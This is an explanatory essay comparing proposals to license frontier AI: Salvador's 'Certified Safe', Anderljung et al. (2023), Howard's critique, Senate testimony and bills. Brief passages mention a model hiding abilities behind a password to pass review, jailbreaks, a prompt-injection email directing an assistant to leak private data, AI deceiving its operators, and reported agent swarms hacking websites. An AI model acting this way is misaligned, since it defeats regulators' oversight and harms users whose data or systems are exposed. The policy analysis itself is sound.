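# Cole Salvador's "Certified Safe" compared with other proposals to license frontier AI

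## Salvador's scheme: approval before training and before use

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the large language models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell as chatbots and as components for other companies' software. In 2024 a US company could legally train a model of any size without a regulator's permission. Since 2023 researchers, company executives, senators and an advocacy group have proposed licensing rules to change this. One of the most detailed is Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a step-by-step plan for a federal regulator that would approve the largest models before training and again before use.

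A regulator can license companies or approve individual models. A company licence lets a developer operate once it meets general standards, such as those for security and testing, much as a bank charter lets a bank take deposits. Model approval depends on tests of the particular model. Salvador proposes model approval, a form of what regulatory scholars call approval regulation, under which a firm may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on test results.

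The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both work this way. A drug company tests a new compound on animals, then in several phases of human trials, and submits the results to FDA reviewers, who take six to ten months to decide. An aircraft maker agrees with the FAA on the requirements for a new design, runs ground and flight tests to meet them, and may build and sell the design once the FAA is satisfied. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that such regimes get their power from pairing mandatory tests with a veto. A firm that needs approval will test as the regulator prescribes, and will test more than it otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is probably higher than its own.

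Salvador was a Harvard undergraduate when he published "Certified Safe" in August 2024, with funding from the University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory. He has since graduated and is a senior analyst for AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, according to AFPI's staff page *Cole Salvador*. He cites Senate testimony by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny of RAND, and a framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, as signs of support for the general idea of licensing frontier AI.

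### The five phases

The scheme most closely follows the FAA's procedure for new aircraft. It has five phases, and each of the first four ends in a gate that the company may not pass without the regulator's approval. Salvador imagines a new "Federal AI Administration" inside the Department of Energy running the scheme, though he thinks an existing agency could run it equally well.

In the first phase, Ideation, the company talks informally with the regulator about its design, the abilities it expects and a possible timetable. The phase ends with a compute report, which states how many arithmetic operations the company plans to use for training. Projects above 10^26 operations go on to certification, and smaller ones normally drop out. Salvador takes this threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. He counts both pretraining (the long stage in which a model learns from a massive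 body of data) and fine-tuning (the shorter stage that shapes it for a use). He also wants the regulator to apply the threshold flexibly, so that it may include a model slightly below it, or one further below it if the design has novel features. He lists new architectures and "projected capabilities" among these features.

The second phase, Before Training, belongs to a Board of independent machine-learning experts, senior officials and whatever consultants the Board asks for. The company may not start the training run until it holds a Training Authorization. It applies with a file in five parts:

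- **Model details:** the architecture, the training data and the planned deployment, for example a public website or paid access for other firms.
- **Training timeline:** the exact number of operations and the schedule for each stage of training.
- **Checkpoint capability estimates:** forecasts of how the model will score on tests at set points during training, with tolerance ranges and the evidence behind them.
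- **Safety measures:** including frequent tests during the run. The measures need a buffer, so that they would still hold for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast.
- **Site certification and security:** data centres that can withstand the thieves whom a model of that value would attract. The regulator can certify a site in advance up to a given security level.

The last item explains why Salvador wants to require approval before training. A trained model is essentially one large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it. If a regulator first reviews the model when the company wants to sell it, the weights may already have been stolen.

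The third phase, Training, lasts several months, and monitoring is one of two jobs that run in parallel. At each checkpoint, the company tests the partly trained model and compares the scores with its forecast. If the scores fall outside the tolerance range, the company must revise its later forecasts. If the revised forecasts point to a much more capable model, it must strengthen safety and security. The Board can stop the run in extreme cases. Salvador's example is a model that is already the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving fast. The Board can also stop the run if it judges that the new forecasts would not have earned an authorization.

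This gives companies a reason to forecast honestly. If they forecast too high, they pay for protection the model does not need, and if they forecast too low, they risk a pause. Researchers can predict a model's average error from its compute quite well, but Salvador concedes in a note that such methods may miss abilities that appear suddenly. He would also accept wide tolerance ranges for very novel models, although these are presumably the most likely to surprise and the ones for which a narrow range would be most useful.

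During training, the regulator and the company also set out what the finished model must pass. The regulator leads on the Certification Basis, the list of requirements for this particular model, and the company leads on a plan of tests that would show the model meets each one. Salvador takes his standard of precision from aviation, where one FAA rule requires emergency lights to stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. An AI counterpart might cap the rate of harmful answers on a named bias test. The regulator can add special conditions for unusual designs, as the FAA did 32 times for the Airbus A380. For instance, if a model turns out to be able to browse the internet by itself, the regulator could require it to obey the files that list which parts of a website automated visitors should not access.

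In the fourth phase, Compliance Showing and Finding, the company runs the tests and uses the results to argue that the model complies. Testers must try to draw out the model's worst behaviour, using methods that real users would have. The regulator gets full access to the model, including its internals, so that it can repeat any experiment the company could run. It repeats a representative sample of the tests, preferably without telling the company which ones, and over the years builds a private stock of its own tests. If the model fails a requirement, the company can offer more evidence, alter the model (and repeat a large sample of the earlier tests) or ask for approval for a narrower use. If the model passes, the Board issues a model deployment card and instructions for continued safety. The card lists the permitted uses, and any other use is illegal.

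The fifth phase lasts as long as the model stays in service. The company and the regulator periodically test the model with the newest techniques, the company reports harmful incidents and near misses, and inspectors visit. The regulator can fine the company, or suspend or revoke the certificate.

### What the scheme leaves open

Salvador describes a procedure for approval but does not propose the safety requirements themselves, so readers cannot tell from the scheme how safe a model would have to be. He advises that the requirements should be demonstrable, specific and comprehensive, and says that a sufficient list would probably be longer than his report.

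Some of the duties are also lighter than the aviation model might suggest. A certificate needs no regular renewal. Developers routinely fine-tune deployed models to fix safety problems, and they only have to notify the regulator when they do. The model generally stays in service while the regulator decides whether the change is big enough to warrant new tests. Salvador also allows that an initial regime might require only the approval before sale and add the approval before training later, once models become more attractive to thieves. Until then, the scheme would lack the part that deals with theft during development.

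He sets no deadline for the regulator either. This is a little surprising, since he recounts how the 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to block an unsafe drug and how the 1962 amendments gave it 180. In his scheme, the company must keep to an agreed timetable, and its delays may push back certification, but the Board has no comparable obligation. Because the company needs explicit approval, it cannot proceed while the Board delays. He also provides no route of appeal. A refused company could presumably still sue under ordinary administrative law, but a lawsuit is a poor remedy in an industry where, by his account, no lead lasts longer than a year.

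### Five deep problems, and the doubts of Carpenter and Ezell

Salvador grades twelve problems with his scheme as shallow, blurry or deep, where a deep problem needs significant further work before approval regulation can succeed. Five are deep:

- companies may deploy models in secret, or swap a certified model for another;
- nobody yet knows how to write a complete Certification Basis;
- nobody can yet show reliably that a model meets one;
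- the compute threshold loses its meaning over time;
- the process may slow American developers enough to cost the US its lead.

He still concludes that none of them looks fatal. Several of his grades respond to Carpenter and Ezell, who ask whether frontier AI has the features that make the FDA's method work. They doubt that it does at present, but stress that they have not shown that the method could never work for AI, and that the right conditions could still develop.

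One doubt about the scheme is what exactly the regulator approves. A drug approved by the FDA is the same molecule that was tested in the trial, but an AI model changes whenever someone, often a customer rather than the developer, fine-tunes it or builds new software around it. This makes it hard to tell when a changed model counts as a new product, or whether evidence about one version applies to the next. Salvador proposes certifying the model itself, leaving applications built on it to other rules, and continuing to test after release. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, testers should consider fine-tuning it too before release. This seems workable for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but it helps much less once the weights are public, because no single company can then recall every copy.

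The harms are harder to assess. Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong (liver damage, for example) and have decades of data on how often it does. Carpenter and Ezell argue that with frontier AI, people may be unable to estimate the probability of the dangers they can name, and may fail to imagine others. They cite the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Salvador replies that a regulator may not need exact probabilities, and could instead require companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. He largely concedes the point about dangers nobody has thought of. He would list the ways a model could cause harm and write a requirement for each, supplemented by public comment and commissioned studies, but he calls the difficulty of completing such a list perhaps the most threatening challenge of all. It is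 hard to see how the scheme could certify that models are safe until someone makes progress on this problem.

On enforcement the two sides are closer than they look. Carpenter and Ezell note that even the FDA struggles: of 85 follow-up studies that it required for drugs approved in 2008, companies had completed 26 five years later. Banks are easier to watch, but US agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners to do it. Salvador thinks secret training is a shallow problem, because a run of 10^26 operations needs a huge data centre and a great deal of money, and Carpenter and Ezell agree that such runs may be detectable. (One of his supports has gone, however. He relied partly on the 2023 executive order's requirement that large data centres report their location and capacity, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.)

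Once an approved training run ends, a company could secretly copy the model for its own engineers to use. It could also show the regulator a model whose full abilities appear only when the user types a password. Volkswagen similarly used software that cut its cars' emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators found out when an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions. Salvador therefore relies heavily on protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. He also argues that companies will comply because they will soon need approval for their next model. He draws this argument from the drug industry and admits that it may apply less well to aviation, where firms depend less on a stream of new designs. Boeing paid more than $2.5 billion over fraud in the certification of its 737 MAX under the FAA process that Salvador uses as his template.

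Solving the other deep problems worsens the last one, delay, because more thorough tests take longer. Salvador expects the regulator to speed up with practice, as the FDA did. The FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, but 11 months would be a very long time in frontier AI.

### Why the threshold drifts

Training compute is a convenient filter because a company knows it in advance and a regulator can check it. But it is only a proxy for what the regulator cares about, the model's capabilities, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Salvador cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months as algorithms improve. Meanwhile, the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

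Together these trends quickly lower the cost of any given ability. Salvador reports that a model with the abilities of a 10^26 run cost more than $150 million in 2024 and will cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. These figures draw on *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a set of projections by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The two rates above give a similar figure for 2028. Over four years, better algorithms halve the cost six times (a factor of 64) and better hardware halves it twice (a factor of 4), so it falls 256-fold, to about $600,000.

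A regulator in this position has reason to lower the threshold, so that it keeps covering every model with dangerous abilities, and also to raise it, so that the regulator isn't overwhelmed by applications from companies no longer anywhere near the frontier. The frontier is moving up fast. CNAS projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s the largest models could use about 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

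Salvador leans towards raising the line. He points out that a single AI chip costs about $30,000, and argues that a regulator that left the line fixed would end up supervising anyone with a few chips. This seems to confuse the cost of reaching a given level of ability with the cost of reaching the line. Most of the 256-fold saving comes from needing fewer operations, so the $1 million model of 2028 would use only about 1.6 × 10^24 of them, far below a fixed line at 10^26. A run that reaches the line becomes cheaper only through better hardware, and would still cost something like $38 million in 2028. More companies could afford that than $150 million, but someone with only a few chips almost certainly could not. Small developers come under the scheme only if the regulator lowers the line to keep up with abilities. The main danger of a fixed line is that capable models will fall below it,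 and raising the line would make this worse.

As remedies, Salvador suggests setting tiers, with heavier duties at higher levels of compute, and letting the regulator raise or lower the threshold. He treats the right filter as an open question. The threshold may also miss capable models because his count includes fine-tuning but leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. A company that gets better results by letting its model work longer on each question therefore adds nothing to its total. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the limits of scaling up pretraining alone could leave regulators with a more diffuse and complex field.

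When Salvador wrote, no known model had crossed the 10^26 threshold, and the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, was on the order of 10^25. Developers can probably reach the threshold now. Carnegie Endowment (2025), in its own proposal for regulating frontier AI, put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A 10^26 run costs about $150 million, so budgets of that size would be enough to reach the threshold or go well past it.

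### Two test models

Two hypothetical models illustrate what the scheme covers. A company plans to train Model A with 2 × 10^26 operations. It wants to use A internally first, for example to help its engineers write code, and later sell access through an API, which lets other firms' software use the model over the internet. Model B arrives 16 months later with the same abilities. If the compute needed to reach those abilities halves every eight months, B needs a quarter as much, or 5 × 10^25 operations.

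Because Model A is at twice the threshold, the company needs a Training Authorization before the run starts and a deployment card before its own engineers may use the finished model. The card for internal use might be easier to get, since Salvador would ask for fewer bias tests when only trusted employees have access. That card would not cover the API, so the company must either apply for both uses at the outset and meet the requirements for both, or return to the Board later with new evidence, for instance that outsiders cannot extract the model's design through the API. Salvador describes no shortened procedure for adding a use to an existing card.

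Model B's reported compute is half the threshold, so by default the regulator never sees the model again. This does not depend much on the eight-month figure, because B falls below the threshold as long as the halving time is shorter than 16 months. The flexible clauses might still cover B. Half the threshold is hardly "slightly less", but the regulator may also include models below the threshold for their novel designs or projected capabilities, and B could qualify on either ground. However, the regulator would have to know about the design or the capabilities. The detailed forecast of a model's abilities is part of the application for a Training Authorization, which only companies already in the process have to file. Before that, the regulator has the compute report and whatever the company chose to mention in informal talks.

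If the threshold fell as fast as the compute requirement, it would be down to 2.5 × 10^25 when B appeared, low enough to cover it. The regulator would have the power to lower the threshold that far, but the lower threshold would also cover every other project between the old level and the new one.

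## Anderljung et al. (2023): licensing as one option among several

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 colleagues (2023) examined what rules frontier AI might need and treated licensing as one possibility. They considered both of Salvador's gates and the same figure of 10^26 operations a year before he published his scheme. They are much less specific than Salvador about how a licence would work, but they say more about whether a government should require one at all.

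Nine of the authors had ties to companies that develop AI: five to OpenAI (one as a contractor), two to Google DeepMind, and one each to Microsoft and Cohere's research arm. The others came from universities, a law firm, and policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The paper does not represent the views of these organisations, or a view shared by all 24 authors. According to a note in the paper, some of those listed only gave feedback or attended a workshop on a draft, and authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim.

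### Why rules about use are not enough

Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. An ability counts as dangerous only if access to the model makes harm significantly more likely. They thought that no model of 2023 had such abilities, but because nobody could predict when these abilities would appear, they advised regulators to assume that the next generation of models might have them.

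Most AI rules at the time dealt with particular uses, for instance in policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung et al. give three reasons why this leaves gaps.

Anderljung et al. call the first the unexpected capabilities problem. As developers used more training compute, particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, sometimes appeared suddenly. Some researchers think these jumps only appear because of all-or-nothing scoring. The authors reply that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a car crashes. Models also gain abilities after release. Users discovered that they could improve a model's reasoning by telling it to think step by step, and customers add fine-tuning and tools such as search engines.

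The deployment safety problem is that a developer may be unable to keep users away from a danger even when it knows about it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. Attackers can also hide commands in text that a model will read. For example, an email that looks harmless to its recipient might contain a command for their AI assistant to send out private data.

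Finally, models spread (the proliferation problem). Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one is much cheaper, so many more people can misuse a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Thieves can also steal a model before its release, and other developers commonly match or beat a new result within one to two years.

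Hospitals and banks will generally obey rules about how they use AI, but criminals and hostile governments will not, so Anderljung et al. conclude that regulation has to begin during development.

### From voluntary standards to licences

Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks: a process for writing safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply. Researchers, ethicists and consumer representatives would help write the standards. Regulators would get information from mandatory disclosure, audits and protected whistleblowers.

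Anderljung et al. describe compliance tools of increasing strictness. In the mildest, companies voluntarily certify that they meet the standards, which the authors consider a useful start but probably insufficient. A supervisory authority could go further by publicly naming offenders, fining them or, in egregious cases, shutting them out of the market, but it would mostly act after a violation. Licensing would require permission in advance. A deployment licence would let a developer release a model widely once it had shown that it met the standards, and a development licence would be necessary even to build one. The authors add in a note that either licence could attach to the company or to the activity, while "Certified Safe" would require approval for each model.

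They have three arguments for licensing development as well as deployment:

- Someone may steal or leak a model before its developer releases it.
- Developers use models internally, and have paid workers test them, well before any wide release.
- A developer may never release a model at all, and instead use it to produce, for example, intellectual property that it then sells.

Licensing the development of frontier AI has precedents. An experimental aircraft in the US needs a special certificate before anyone can test it, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. A development licence might require good security and a risk assessment before each new training run.

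Anderljung et al. do not recommend either licence for the models available in 2023, because they thought licensing could impose an excessive burden on them. They think licensing is justified only for the riskiest activities, when there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They also want governments to invest early in standards, tests and expert staff, because companies can easily capture a regulator that knows much less than they do. They suggest that subsidies could help smaller firms with the cost of compliance, which *Certified Safe* quotes with approval.

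US states have since adopted some of the less demanding parts of this programme. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation reported in August 2026 that three states had passed laws on frontier safety frameworks (ARI 2026). The best known are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, which require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state. These two laws give regulators much of the visibility that Anderljung and colleagues wanted. They do less to set standards, because each company writes its own framework. Neither law requires a licence.

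According to ARI, the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified, while Congress is still considering bills. The affected companies face something like a deployment licence, but without the published standards that were supposed to come first.

### The proposed standards, and what Salvador adds

Anderljung and colleagues suggest what the standards might contain. Developers would test each model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would check the results. The assessed risk would then determine how the developer may release the model.

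| Assessed risk | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer simple school questions about biology | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads and synthesises research as well as a human but has no new insights | Close monitoring, and limits on giving the weights to high-risk parties |
| Severe risk, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines and could also predict pathogens that escape them | Identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning, bans on some uses |
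| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No deployment; the developer secures the model and considers deleting it |

Salvador turns many of these ideas into documents and tests that a regulator could enforce. Anderljung et al. suggest that developers predict a model's abilities before training, for example by experimenting on smaller versions. *Certified Safe* turns this into forecasts with tolerance ranges, which the Board can use to refuse or stop a training run. Anderljung et al. also ask for outside scrutiny, which Salvador provides by having the regulator repeat a sample of the company's tests. He imagines a particular agency to do this work, while Anderljung et al. decline to say which body should.

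Anderljung et al. propose stricter oversight after release than Salvador does. They suggest a lighter version of the risk assessment about every three months, and another before any large update. Salvador asks only for "periodic" tests and lets a developer fine-tune a deployed model as long as it notifies the regulator. Anderljung et al. also raise the idea of limiting how much more compute a new model may use than the largest one known to be safe, which Salvador's scheme does not do.

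The proposals differ partly on when licensing is justified. Salvador describes frontier AI as already a high-risk industry, and his full scheme requires licences for both development and deployment. Anderljung et al. wait for stronger evidence and are undecided about licensing development. But Salvador accepts that an early regime might cover only deployment, and his threshold excluded every model known when he wrote. Neither proposal would have required a licence for the models that existed when it appeared.

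Neither Anderljung et al. (2023) nor "Certified Safe" gives the regulator a finished set of standards. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024), which shares two authors with the 2023 paper, recommends starting with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be "safe and secure". Regulators would closely watch how developers apply the principles, urgently build up expertise, and write more specific rules over time. The paper assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with some uncertainty. Salvador prefers precise, measurable requirements but concedes that the early ones may have to be closer to principles. Vague principles would probably cause companies more difficulty under licensing than under fines, because a company could spend $150 million on training without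 knowing what would get the model approved.

### Howard's objection

Anderljung et al. thank Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, for feedback, but he was not persuaded. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that licensing would concentrate power so much that it could be worse than the dangers it is meant to prevent.

He starts from the claim that nobody can make a general-purpose tool that is impossible to misuse, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model. A regulator that insists on safe models will therefore push developers to keep the full model private and offer the public only a narrow service, such as a chatbot. People inside the company can still fine-tune the full model, study its weights and use it to build a better successor, so their lead over everyone else grows. A licensing board would decide who else gets this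 access, which would make it potentially the most powerful group in the world and an obvious target for capture.

Howard also expects the controls to fail. Spies and criminals can copy weights, large companies and most governments can afford the roughly $100 million that a training run cost, and volunteers could pool the chips in their gaming computers. He would rather regulate use, by holding people liable for the harm they do with AI and requiring disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure. He thinks open models, whose weights anyone can download, would let many more people look for flaws and build defences.

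Anderljung and colleagues concede part of this, warning that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies and that governments could abuse their new authority. In response, they propose powers to stop abuses of market dominance, public support for wide access to low-risk systems, and help for small firms. They also suggest guarding against regulatory capture with independent experts, a broad range of interest groups in rulemaking, and a waiting period before officials can work for the companies they regulated. They call open release an important public good, but would hold back potentially dangerous models until they can be released safely, much as security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the vendor has a fix.

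Howard's case for regulating only use seems weak on theft. He argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But liability will hardly deter a foreign intelligence service that has stolen the weights. If weights are as easy to copy as he thinks, that is a reason to require good security before training starts. His point about unequal access is harder to answer. None of the authors' remedies would give outsiders the strongest models, and subsidies for compliance don't pay for a training run. Salvador would require approval for internal use, which would at least let a regulator see what a company does with its own model, but the company would keep its advantage.

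Much of the disagreement depends on what training will cost. Anderljung and colleagues accept that if millions of people could build frontier models, regulation might have to shift towards controlling use and defending against dangerous abilities, which is close to what Howard wants. If the cost of training a model with a given ability falls as fast as Salvador suggests, licensing can control access to that ability for only a few years.

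### Where the line falls for Models A and B

A definition based on possible danger is awkward for a regulator, who has to estimate what a model might do before knowing whether the law covers it. Anderljung and colleagues admit their definition is too imprecise for a statute and discuss several substitutes without settling on one. The simplest is a training compute threshold. They suggest an initial rule might exempt every model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so that academics and small companies can be sure they are not covered. A training run of that size cost about $100 million or more in compute alone, so a company that reached the threshold could presumably afford to comply.

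Anderljung et al. share Salvador's concern that a fixed compute threshold will become outdated. He leans towards raising the threshold and leaves changes to the regulator. They suggest a formula that would lower it automatically as benchmark results show that developers can do more with less compute, much as US law adjusts some dollar amounts for inflation. This would do more to keep capable models covered, but it would also lead to more licence applications.

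Model A, at 2 × 10^26 operations, is above the exemption. What its developer must do depends on which option lawmakers have adopted. Under a supervisory authority, the company could train and use A without prior permission, but would face penalties if it broke the standards. A deployment licence would apply only to wide release, so the company could use A internally without permission but would need it before selling access through the API. Of the three options, only a development licence would require permission before training. Salvador's scheme requires approval before training, before internal use and before the API launch.

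Model B, at 5 × 10^25, is not covered under either a fixed exemption or Salvador's default threshold. The automatic formula would probably cover it. A and B score the same on benchmarks, so a formula that fully tracked the efficiency gain would have lowered the threshold far enough by the time B appeared, without anyone having to notice B or decide to include it.

The danger-based definition also treats the two models alike, since B can do whatever A can. Some of the authors would prefer to regulate only work that advances the frontier, such as training runs larger than those used for any deployed system. B would then be exempt even if A had turned out to be dangerous, because B arrives 16 months later with no new abilities.

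B's developer might still have some duties if it planned to publish the weights, because another company could download B and train it further until its total training compute passed 10^26 operations. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest minimal requirements for the open release of models within a factor of 10 or 100 of the threshold, and B is within a factor of two.

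## The Senate: testimony, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and later bills

Witnesses had already called for AI licensing before two Senate committees when Anderljung and colleagues published their paper in July 2023. The witnesses did not all mean the same thing by licensing, and one of them did not want a new agency.

### What the witnesses asked for

Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, spoke first. On 19 April 2023, he told an Armed Services subcommittee hearing on military uses of AI that "we need a licensing regime". He worried mostly about the spread of powerful models. He wanted the government to be able to stop companies from freely sharing tools above a certain size and ability, and to require security guarantees before anyone deployed them.

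On 16 May three witnesses appeared before the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. The agency would enforce safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, and independent experts would audit compliance. His written statement was more cautious, suggesting either licensing or registration for developing and releasing highly capable models. Under registration alone, the government would learn only that a model exists. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them.

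Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, preferred to build on existing regulators. She asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones. A company could then train and sell a general-purpose model without a licence, and the rules would apply when, for example, a bank used it to decide on loans. Howard's proposal to regulate use is similar.

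Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the same subcommittee on 25 July that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, including some by outside experts and by national security specialists in government. He also asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain and to fund research on measurement, because the science of testing models was still immature. CSET, a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, says its director told a House committee in June 2023 that the US might need a new organisation "to license AI software".

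*Certified Safe* counts Altman, Amodei and Matheny among the public supporters of approval regulation. This was fair to say of Altman and Amodei when Salvador wrote. Salvador quotes Altman's written answers after the hearing, which supported "pre-deployment risk assessments" as part of licensing. Salvador mentions Amodei only in a footnote and doesn't quote him, but Amodei's proposal may fit the definition best of the three, since a model that has to pass tests before release needs somebody's approval. Matheny is a weaker example. He asked for licences and security, but the passage Salvador quotes contains nothing about proving each model safe by experiment. None of the three described a procedure as demanding as the Training Authorization, though Altman's written statement extended to development.

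Altman later changed his position. At a Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be for the US to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style process of prior approval. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". The question was leading, and someone could oppose such a process and still want licences for a few of the most powerful models. But it is hard to cite Altman as a supporter of approval regulation after that answer.

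### The framework of September 2023

Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican. On 7 September 2023 they published a framework for a future AI law, which Blumenthal's office posted as a single page. The first of the framework's five parts is licensing.

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants. It would cooperate with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general with equal powers, and its staff would follow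 strong conflict-of-interest rules.

The second part would let people sue an AI company themselves, without waiting for the regulator, when its model breaches their privacy, violates their civil rights or causes them other harm that courts recognise. Congress would also make clear that Section 230 does not apply to AI. This provision of a 1996 law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and an AI company might otherwise invoke it if its chatbot defamed someone.

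The rest of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework deals with exports, transparency and consumers. Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and significant incidents. People would have a right to know when a company uses AI to make an important decision about them, and to ask for a human review.

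The framework is much broader than Salvador's scheme. A facial recognition system needs only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, so his regulator would never review it, even though a false match can put an innocent person in jail. The framework also lets victims sue. Salvador mentions companies' liability for negligence only in a note, as another cost they take into account. One advantage of lawsuits over his Certification Basis is that a court can act even if nobody foresaw the danger and wrote a requirement for it. But lawsuits would do little about the worst cases, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

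The framework licenses companies and does not approve individual models. Developers must have a testing programme, but the senators set no result that a model must reach and do not say that the oversight body could stop a licensed company from releasing a particular model. Salvador concedes in a note that some of the congressional proposals are not strictly approval regulation, and this one, as written, is not.

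The framework also contains little about model theft. Export controls restrict companies that want to send a model abroad but do not stop thieves from copying its weights. A licensing body could presumably require good security as part of risk management, but the framework does not mention this. Salvador wants strict protection for companies' confidential information and cites the FAA, which shields aircraft designs from freedom-of-information requests, while Blumenthal and Hawley put more weight on letting researchers and the public see how models perform. A regulator could probably do both by publishing incidents and withholding designs.

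### The 2025 bill

Two years later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a federal testing programme for the largest models and require their developers to take part.

The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Salvador's scheme. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up the programme within the Energy Department. Salvador had also placed his hypothetical regulator there, though he named the Commerce Department as another suitable home. Nothing in the bill suggests that the senators took the idea from him. The Energy Department already runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has experience with the kind of classified testing that the bill requires.

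The programme would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition includes loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators. It also includes significant damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market, which would be very hard to measure by testing a model before its release. Testers would try to get round a model's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers would. The developer would have to hand over whatever the Secretary needs for the programme, which may include the code, the training data and the weights.

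The bill bars anyone from deploying a covered system unless they take part in the programme and supply this material. The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. At the minimum rate, fines would take about five months to reach $150 million, the cost of a 10^26 run in 2024, so the minimum alone might not deter a company that expects to earn more than that from an early release.

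The bill sets no standard that a model must pass before deployment, although its bar on deployment resembles approval regulation. After the tests, the developer receives a report on the risks and recommendations for containing them. The Secretary has no power to refuse deployment, and a developer that has cooperated fully may release a model that did badly. The bill does not plainly say that the developer must wait for the results.

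This makes more sense if the programme is a first step. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results, and update it every year. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. The bill puts off the veto until the government has evidence about what models can do, which is roughly the order that Anderljung and colleagues recommended. Salvador also urges agencies to improve their tests before any approval regime begins. However, Congress might do nothing with the plan, and developers would then have to submit to tests that no one can act on.

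A year after its introduction, the bill had not had a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for one. In a letter, the senators cited recent incidents in which swarms of AI agents had hacked public websites, and argued that industry-led testing was not enough. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November elections. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the senators will have to reintroduce it.

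### Models A and B under the framework and the bill

Model A, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, is far larger than GPT-4, so the 2023 framework clearly covers its developer. The company would have to register and show that it has the four programmes. It could then train A without further permission. The framework does not define "pre-deployment", so it is unclear whether the company would have to test A before its own engineers used it. It would have to test A before selling access to outsiders, but the oversight body would not necessarily see the results.

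The framework covers Model B (5 × 10^25) just as clearly, because the senators set no compute threshold. It does better here than Salvador's default rule, which does not cover B. However, the framework's example, GPT-4, is a fixed level of ability, and the price of reaching it keeps falling. The number of licences would therefore grow as the rule gradually came to cover small companies and university groups. If B's developer already held a licence for earlier work, it would need no new permission for B.

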